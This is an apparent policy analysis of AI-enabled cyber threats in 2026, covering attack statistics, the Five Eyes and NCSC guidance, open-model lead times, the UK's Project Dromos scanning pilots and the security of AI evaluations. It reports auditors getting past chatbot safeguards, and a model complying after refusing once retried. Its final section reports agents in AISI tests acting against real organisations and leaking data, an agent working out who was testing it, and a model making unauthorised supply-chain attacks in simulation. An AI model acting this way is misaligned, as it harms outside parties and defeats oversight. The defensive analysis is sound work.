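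These statements can all be true. Attackers may be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have made by hand, in which case AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than the total. Organisations may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks, especially since the NCSC says the current tools are noisy and easy to detect. Without published numbers, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise comes from additional attacks.

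Criminals and state-backed groups are carrying out attacks with software made for security testing, such as Artex, a framework reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission. They run it with cheap open AI models or with model access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that the tools give a typical attacker no new abilities. The tools do make attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, so an attacker can find in minutes an exposed password that nobody had noticed for years.

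The 2025 assessment predicted this well. It forecast more attacks of familiar kinds rather than new ones, and expected most groups to adapt commercial and open models and skilled criminals to repurpose AI penetration-testing tools. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) still holds that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase the speed and scale of their attacks.

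The thresholds were less informative about this rise. The tools do not depend on a model with a Critical rating, so a group that had never used such a model could have attacked a company this autumn. In the scenario model, the rise was mainly in the number of attempts. So far, a planner who watched only the best models' scores would have been tracking the wrong input.

### Weak safeguards and real uplift

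The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ordinary chatbots would help someone plan an attack. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all did. Two produced plans for attacks with homemade bombs and two for attacks on the electricity grid, each in under 12 hours. The chatbots' safeguards were triggered every time, for example by refusing or suspending the account, but investigators got past them with common techniques.

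These results are fairly strong evidence about safeguards. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the investigators tested each platform only once. Four successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate as low as 40%, but someone planning an attack can keep trying, and a safeguard that fails four times in ten will not stop them. The companies told the GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests in spring.

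The audit is much weaker evidence of uplift. The GAO says the information was not new, but the chatbots combined it into a plan in hours instead of weeks or months. The audit had no comparison group using only a search engine, so the figure of weeks or months is an estimate. The GAO's investigators are also not typical attackers. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. These checks show that a plan looks workable to a specialist, but not that a beginner could carry it out. In the laboratory trial, beginners with AI did better at many early steps but did not clearly finish more often.

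Real cases leave the same doubt. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan shootings, and users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with an Anthropic model. These cases show that some violent people turn to chatbots, but not how many of the attacks would have failed or never happened without a chatbot.

A trial with three groups could separate the two questions. One group would use only the internet, another the released chatbot, and the third the same model without safeguards. Experts would then judge the plans without knowing who wrote them. Two hypothetical results show why the third group matters.

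| Share of people with a workable plan | Large uplift | Small uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 20% | 20% |
| Released chatbot | 45% | 22% |
| Model without safeguards | 50% | 22% |

In both columns, the safeguards are weak enough that a skilled auditor could get a plan out of the chatbot. Perfect safeguards would cut the share of people with a workable plan from 45% to 20% if the uplift is large, but only from 22% to 20% if it is small. With the small uplift, a government would probably prevent more attacks by spending the money on protecting substations and controlling explosive materials instead.

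## How governments and defenders have responded

Even if attackers can get round a model's safeguards, governments can make the targets harder to attack, and most official advice from 2026 explains how. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an alliance of intelligence agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, took the unusual step of publishing a joint warning about AI and cyber risk. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote (quoted in Martin). They expected AI mainly to make familiar attacks faster and more effective, and thought the most advanced operations would remain limited to a few capable states.

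Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a law firm's summary of the statement, lists five recommended actions:

- connect fewer systems to the internet;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support;
- limit who can log in to critical systems, and check identities more strictly;
- rehearse the response to an attack, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

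The NCSC put similar measures in order of priority on 1 December. According to KBY Technologies, it wants organisations to start with the machines and services that outsiders can reach. They should disconnect whatever does not need the internet, move much of the rest behind a login system or a private connection (VPN), and install security fixes within hours instead of days. Next, they should plan to remove or replace old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, update or monitor, and meanwhile assume that an attacker may already control them. The remaining measures apply to the whole network and include passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, and tested backups.

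### How the measures answer AI attackers

Each measure counters something that AI attackers do well.

| Strength | Evidence | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every way in | At Stanford, ARTEMIS followed up to eight leads at once | Expose fewer services |
| Speed | Agents find in minutes a forgotten key that people had missed for years | Install fixes within hours |
| Low cost | A median of $168 per success on Zero Energy | Remove easy targets such as old systems and weak passwords |
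| Persistence | GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for 15 hours before it succeeded | Monitor the network as if an attacker were already inside |
| Rapid improvement | Hacking time horizons doubled every four to six months | Redo risk assessments from 2025 or earlier |

Exposing fewer services helps more against an agent than against a person. Suppose a company has 200 services open to the internet, and each independently has a 1% chance of an exploitable weakness. An attacker who tries n of them finds at least one weakness with probability

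1 − 0.99^n

A person with time to try 20 of a company's 200 services has an 18% chance of succeeding, while an agent that tries all 200 has an 87% chance. If the company disconnects 150 services, the agent's chance falls to about 40%, but the person's stays at 18% because more than 20 services remain. A company that judged its exposure by what human testers could find in a week would have seen little reason to reduce it.

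Faster updates matter because a published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Suppose this takes people a week and an AI agent 12 hours. A company that installs fixes after five days used to be safe, but is now exposed for four and a half days per fix, or 90 days a year if 20 such fixes are spread over the year. Updating faster leaves less time for testing, and a faulty update can stop the service it was meant to protect. For industrial equipment that can rarely be updated, isolation is often more realistic than a deadline of hours.

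Planning for an attacker who is already inside depends on detecting the attacker. Today's AI attack tools are noisy, but that helps only if monitoring picks up the noise, and Martin reports the NCSC's warning that future tools may be built for stealth. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes a test in which the institute's staff ran models against a copy of its own cloud systems. One basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's actions as security events. A more advanced system flagged repeated attempts to take over login credentials, along with unusual traffic. Organisations can run an agent against their own alert systems to see what those systems detect.

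Passkeys protect people's logins, but many of the exposed credentials that agents find are keys that one program uses to connect to another. Defenders have to find and replace those keys separately.

### Whether any of this is new

The NCSC says its advice is not new, and for the main measures that is true. New Zealand's cyber agency, also called the NCSC, published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) in April, and by June it was advising organisations to install updates frequently, reduce their exposure to the internet and assume compromise. Digital Watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks* reports that Australia told its government bodies in May to prepare for a "vulnerability storm" by applying existing security controls.

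Some details are new, however. An update deadline measured in hours is far stricter than the monthly scans and fixing deadlines at Stanford. Treating a one-year-old risk assessment as obsolete is also new for boards. The guidance now covers the organisation's own AI too. New Zealand's agency advises limiting what an AI system can access when it searches for flaws. The Five Eyes agencies warn that AI built into business software gives attackers new openings, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a document or web page it will read.

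The NCSC also claims that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That is good evidence about the cheap tools in use this autumn, but weaker evidence about the next ones, because an agency mostly sees detected attacks and its sample will miss stealthy ones. The models that beat Zero Energy also did so on a network that followed many of the recommended practices, although it had some gaps.

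The advice may be old and sound, but many organisations have not followed it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", such as running outdated systems to save money. Another warning will do little to change that, but money or law might. The UK government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. In the United States, CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that Congress should require, or at least strongly encourage, a thorough check of government and civilian networks. It also recommends that the government act as a clearing house that decides which flaws to fix first, and pay for work in the most vulnerable sectors.

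### Planning by lead time

A developer can restrict a closed model, monitor its users and withdraw it. None of this works for an open-weight model, because anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards. When a closed model shows a dangerous ability for the first time, planners can therefore estimate when the ability will spread:

expected spread = date of the first closed model + usual gap between closed and open models

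In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two open-weight models to estimate how far such models lag behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on 70 short hacking tasks, but on a simulated network called The Last Ones it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. These results put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI treats the simulated network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks to test on. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

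Two later estimates differ. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) is from October. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the gap at about three months, based on Artificial Analysis's scores, which cover general ability. The last column applies each gap to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in mid-November.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gap | Open-weight equivalent |
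|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Mid-May to mid-June 2027 |
| Raschka, December | General ability | About 3 months | Mid-February 2027 |

Open models may well be further behind on hacking than on other work. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, jointly found that the open model Kimi K3 trailed the leading US closed models on cyber ability. The first two estimates are therefore more relevant to a security plan, and Raschka's is a reasonable guide to the earliest date.

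Even so, the dates in the table could be too late. GPT-6 Astra also beat Zero Energy, and AISI published other tests of that model on 28 September. Counting from then would make every date about seven weeks earlier. The dates could also be too early, since AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jumps that closed models made in 2026.

Suppose a hospital starts work on Monday 7 December. It sets its early date at the end of January by counting AISI's shortest gap from GPT-6 Astra, and its late date at mid-June by counting the longest gap from GPT-6.2 Astra. The time each job needs is invented.

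| Job | Time needed | Finished | Before the early date? | Before the late date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect services that don't need the internet | 2 weeks | 21 December | Yes | Yes |
| Give administrators passkeys | 7 weeks | 25 January | Yes | Yes |
| Set up overnight monitoring | 4 months | Early April | No | Yes |
| Replace an old booking server | 9 months | Early September | No | No |

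On any of these estimates, the hospital cannot replace the booking server in time, so it should take the server off the internet in December and let staff use it only from inside the building. For monitoring, it could hire an outside firm from February to April, or switch off remote access at night. It should also revise the plan if an open model beats a range like Zero Energy sooner than expected. The hospital would spend some money by finishing early, but it could have to cancel operations for weeks if it finished late.

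Attacks also become cheaper when an ability spreads. AISI estimated that a long run on its range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Safeguards made little difference, since V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts. The price matters because the number of attempts had the largest effect on expected harm in the criminal gang scenario.

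Lead time has one serious weakness as a planning method. It estimates when open models will reach a particular level of ability, not when the danger starts. Criminals already break in with weaker models, and some buy illegal access to closed ones. The hospital's early jobs would therefore be worth doing even if no open model ever caught up.

### Who gains more from AI

David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders. Martin explains that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because the exploit either works or doesn't. Defensive work often has no such signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. Mistakes also do more harm to defenders, because a badly chosen firewall rule can shut down part of the business, while a failed attack does the attacker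 very little harm. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows the defence.

His argument fits the results of the six cases, in which AI did best on tasks that software could grade. It applies most strongly to fighting an intruder on a live network and is much weaker for finding flaws, because defenders can test an exploit on a copy of their own system and see as clearly as an attacker whether it works.

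The evidence on finding flaws favours defenders. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 22 in earlier testing with Claude Opus. Fourteen of the 22 were high-severity, but nobody has disclosed how serious the 271 were. Large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, says in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* that government teams are finding flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find.

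The NCSC's annual review, published six weeks after Chismon's post, states that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their networks and can monitor and change them. The review adds that defenders will need investment and clear direction to realise this advantage. The two positions are compatible if attackers gain first and defenders later. In a simple model, a program has 200 flaws. Attackers find each with probability a and defenders with probability d, independently, and defenders fix a share f of what they find before anyone attacks. The number of flaws that attackers can use is

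200 × a × (1 − f × d)

| Chance of finding each flaw, for both sides | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 75 |
| 80% | 32 | 96 |

Both sides improve equally in this example. If defenders fix everything they find, attackers do better for a while and then fall back to where they started, but if defenders fix only half, attackers keep gaining. In practice, the two sides often use similar models and so find many of the same flaws, which helps only the defenders who act promptly.

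The dispute is therefore mainly about how fast defenders fix flaws, and the record number of fixes doesn't settle it. A fix protects only the organisations that install it, and it shows attackers where to look in everyone else's systems. According to the NCSC's review, even state-backed hackers often get in through flaws for which a fix already exists.

### Project Dromos

The UK government has used AI to scan its own software in two pilots, known as Project Dromos. The primary report on the first is the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026. In that pilot, teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan code the government had already made public. Attackers could read the same code, so the government had good reason to scan it first.

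Each team built its own tools. One team passed every set of code through six AI agents in turn, each checking and challenging the previous agent's work. One agent lowered the rating of a flaw after finding that a backup mechanism already guarded against it. Another team ran ordinary scanners first, then had a model investigate the leads and combine separate weaknesses into possible attacks.

The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. The most instructive flaw was in an automated process that supported an important digital service. Outsiders could propose changes to the code, and the system's protections against strangers covered their proposals but not comments on them. A specially written comment could also start the process, which then copied text from the comment into a command that it ran. A stranger could have run code on the government's build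 system and perhaps stolen the credentials stored there, which could have let them take over the project.

The two pilots found a total of 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories across 18 departments, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament in October (Narayan, 2026). *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that departments have fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

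The government has not published a breakdown of the total by severity, so readers can't tell whether 10 or 500 of the flaws were dangerous. Some of the first 407 were already known and guarded against. Official wording also varies. Narayan says the pilots found and addressed vulnerabilities, while the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls them "potential" vulnerabilities. Nobody asked penetration testers to search the same code for the same time, so there is no human baseline.

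The pilots still show that a cheap search can find serious flaws that normal reviews missed. The government is spending another £24 million to extend the programme. Tokens were so cheap in the first pilot that most of the new money will probably have to pay for people and repairs. In late November, attackers who may have used AI hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and officials took systems offline as a precaution. The attack provides little evidence about the value of Dromos unless the government discloses whether the pilots had covered the affected systems.

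The UK government plans a larger programme for the rest of the economy. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, quotes a minister who said Britain could not rely entirely on foreign technology. The £130 million matches the combined funding for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure (£70 million) and the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents (£60 million).

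Dependence on foreign models is a risk for such programmes, and at least one Dromos team built its tools on Anthropic's Claude. On 12 June the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, then lifted them 18 days later. A country whose defences relied on those models would have had very little time to find a replacement. The Coordination Centre found, somewhat reassuringly, that many models scanned code about equally well when the surrounding tools were good, though the same is presumably true for attackers.

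*Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that selected US agencies can try a tool in which teams of AI agents find flaws and then test whether an attacker could exploit them. The testing matters because unchecked findings can take up a lot of staff time.

### False alarms and staff time

AISI tested its own cloud systems over two weeks, using a copy that contained no real data. Its staff asked a coding agent to review the source code, let an autonomous agent probe the system with an ordinary researcher's access, and had a security specialist direct a model step by step.

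| Method | Effort to set up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review of source code | Lowest | Most "high" and "critical" reports, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
| Autonomous agent | Higher | Found a serious attack in five linked steps |
| Specialist directing a model | Highest | Found the same underlying weakness |

The code review looked cheapest but took the most staff time. Some of the flaws the model reported were deliberate design choices, and others were harmless because code the model had not checked protected against them. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which reports mattered, and few organisations can spare many of them.

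The other two methods gave AISI fewer but more useful results. The five-step attack let an ordinary user access other people's data, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150, and tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

Token prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of an AI search. If an engineer paid £50 an hour had needed two hours to check each of the 407 findings in the first Dromos pilot, the checking would have taken 814 hours and cost £40,700, about three times as much as the tokens. That is five months' work for one person, not counting repairs. An organisation with one such engineer would do better to scan its ten most exposed systems well than to scan everything and leave the reports unread.

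Automated responses to attacks need even more care than automated searches. Chismon suggests judging each proposed use of AI by five factors: its reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the action is and how easily someone can reverse it. Having AI summarise threat reports for an analyst is low-risk on all five. Blocking one employee's account for ten minutes is also fairly safe, since the employee can phone the help desk. Letting an agent disconnect a hospital's records system is dangerous on nearly all of them, even if the agent would usually be right to do so.

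Cyber Shield will have to meet this standard. Its first phase is supposed to detect and block attacks inside organisations across the country, but Chismon, whose agency is building it, says autonomous agents are not ready to be relied on for defence. The NCSC plans to publish a research agenda on the unsolved problems. Until that research produces results, the agents could recommend a block and leave the decision to a person, at least where a mistake would be hard to undo.

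### Making the tests themselves safe

Testing can also cause harm, as AISI discovered when its agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour. It then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing.

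AISI's first changes were to tighten controls on internet access, start monitoring evaluations as they run, and reconsider how it designs the tasks and their environments. Of these, real-time monitoring would have mattered most in July, because staff learned of the agents' behaviour from the data transfers rather than from watching the runs. AISI says some of the security work is unfinished.

Less internet access makes tests safer but also less realistic. AISI had given the agents a connection because a real attacker would have one. Without it, a model can't look up a known flaw or download a tool, so a test may understate what the model could do. Zero Energy had no internet connection, and the two Astra models built their own tools, but a weaker model might have failed because it couldn't download them.

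Isolation is also imperfect. In April AISI reported that an agent in a supposedly sealed environment had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI can study some dangerous behaviour entirely in simulation. In September it found that, in simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The tests put no real software at risk, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently outside one.

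The pause lasted about two months, a long time when open models are only four to seven months behind. Restarting was still the right decision, since without these tests the government would have had to rely on the developers' own assessments. The government also depends on those developers for access to their models. Narayan told Parliament in October that officials had been negotiating with AI companies and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models.

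Other governments have begun to treat test security as a separate subject. Australia has published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. The UK is drawing up plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and is considering whether the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, should make organisations report near misses. A reporting rule would be most useful if it covered AI developers and testers as well as hospitals and power companies, because the best-documented incidents of 2026 began in evaluations run by those developers and testers.
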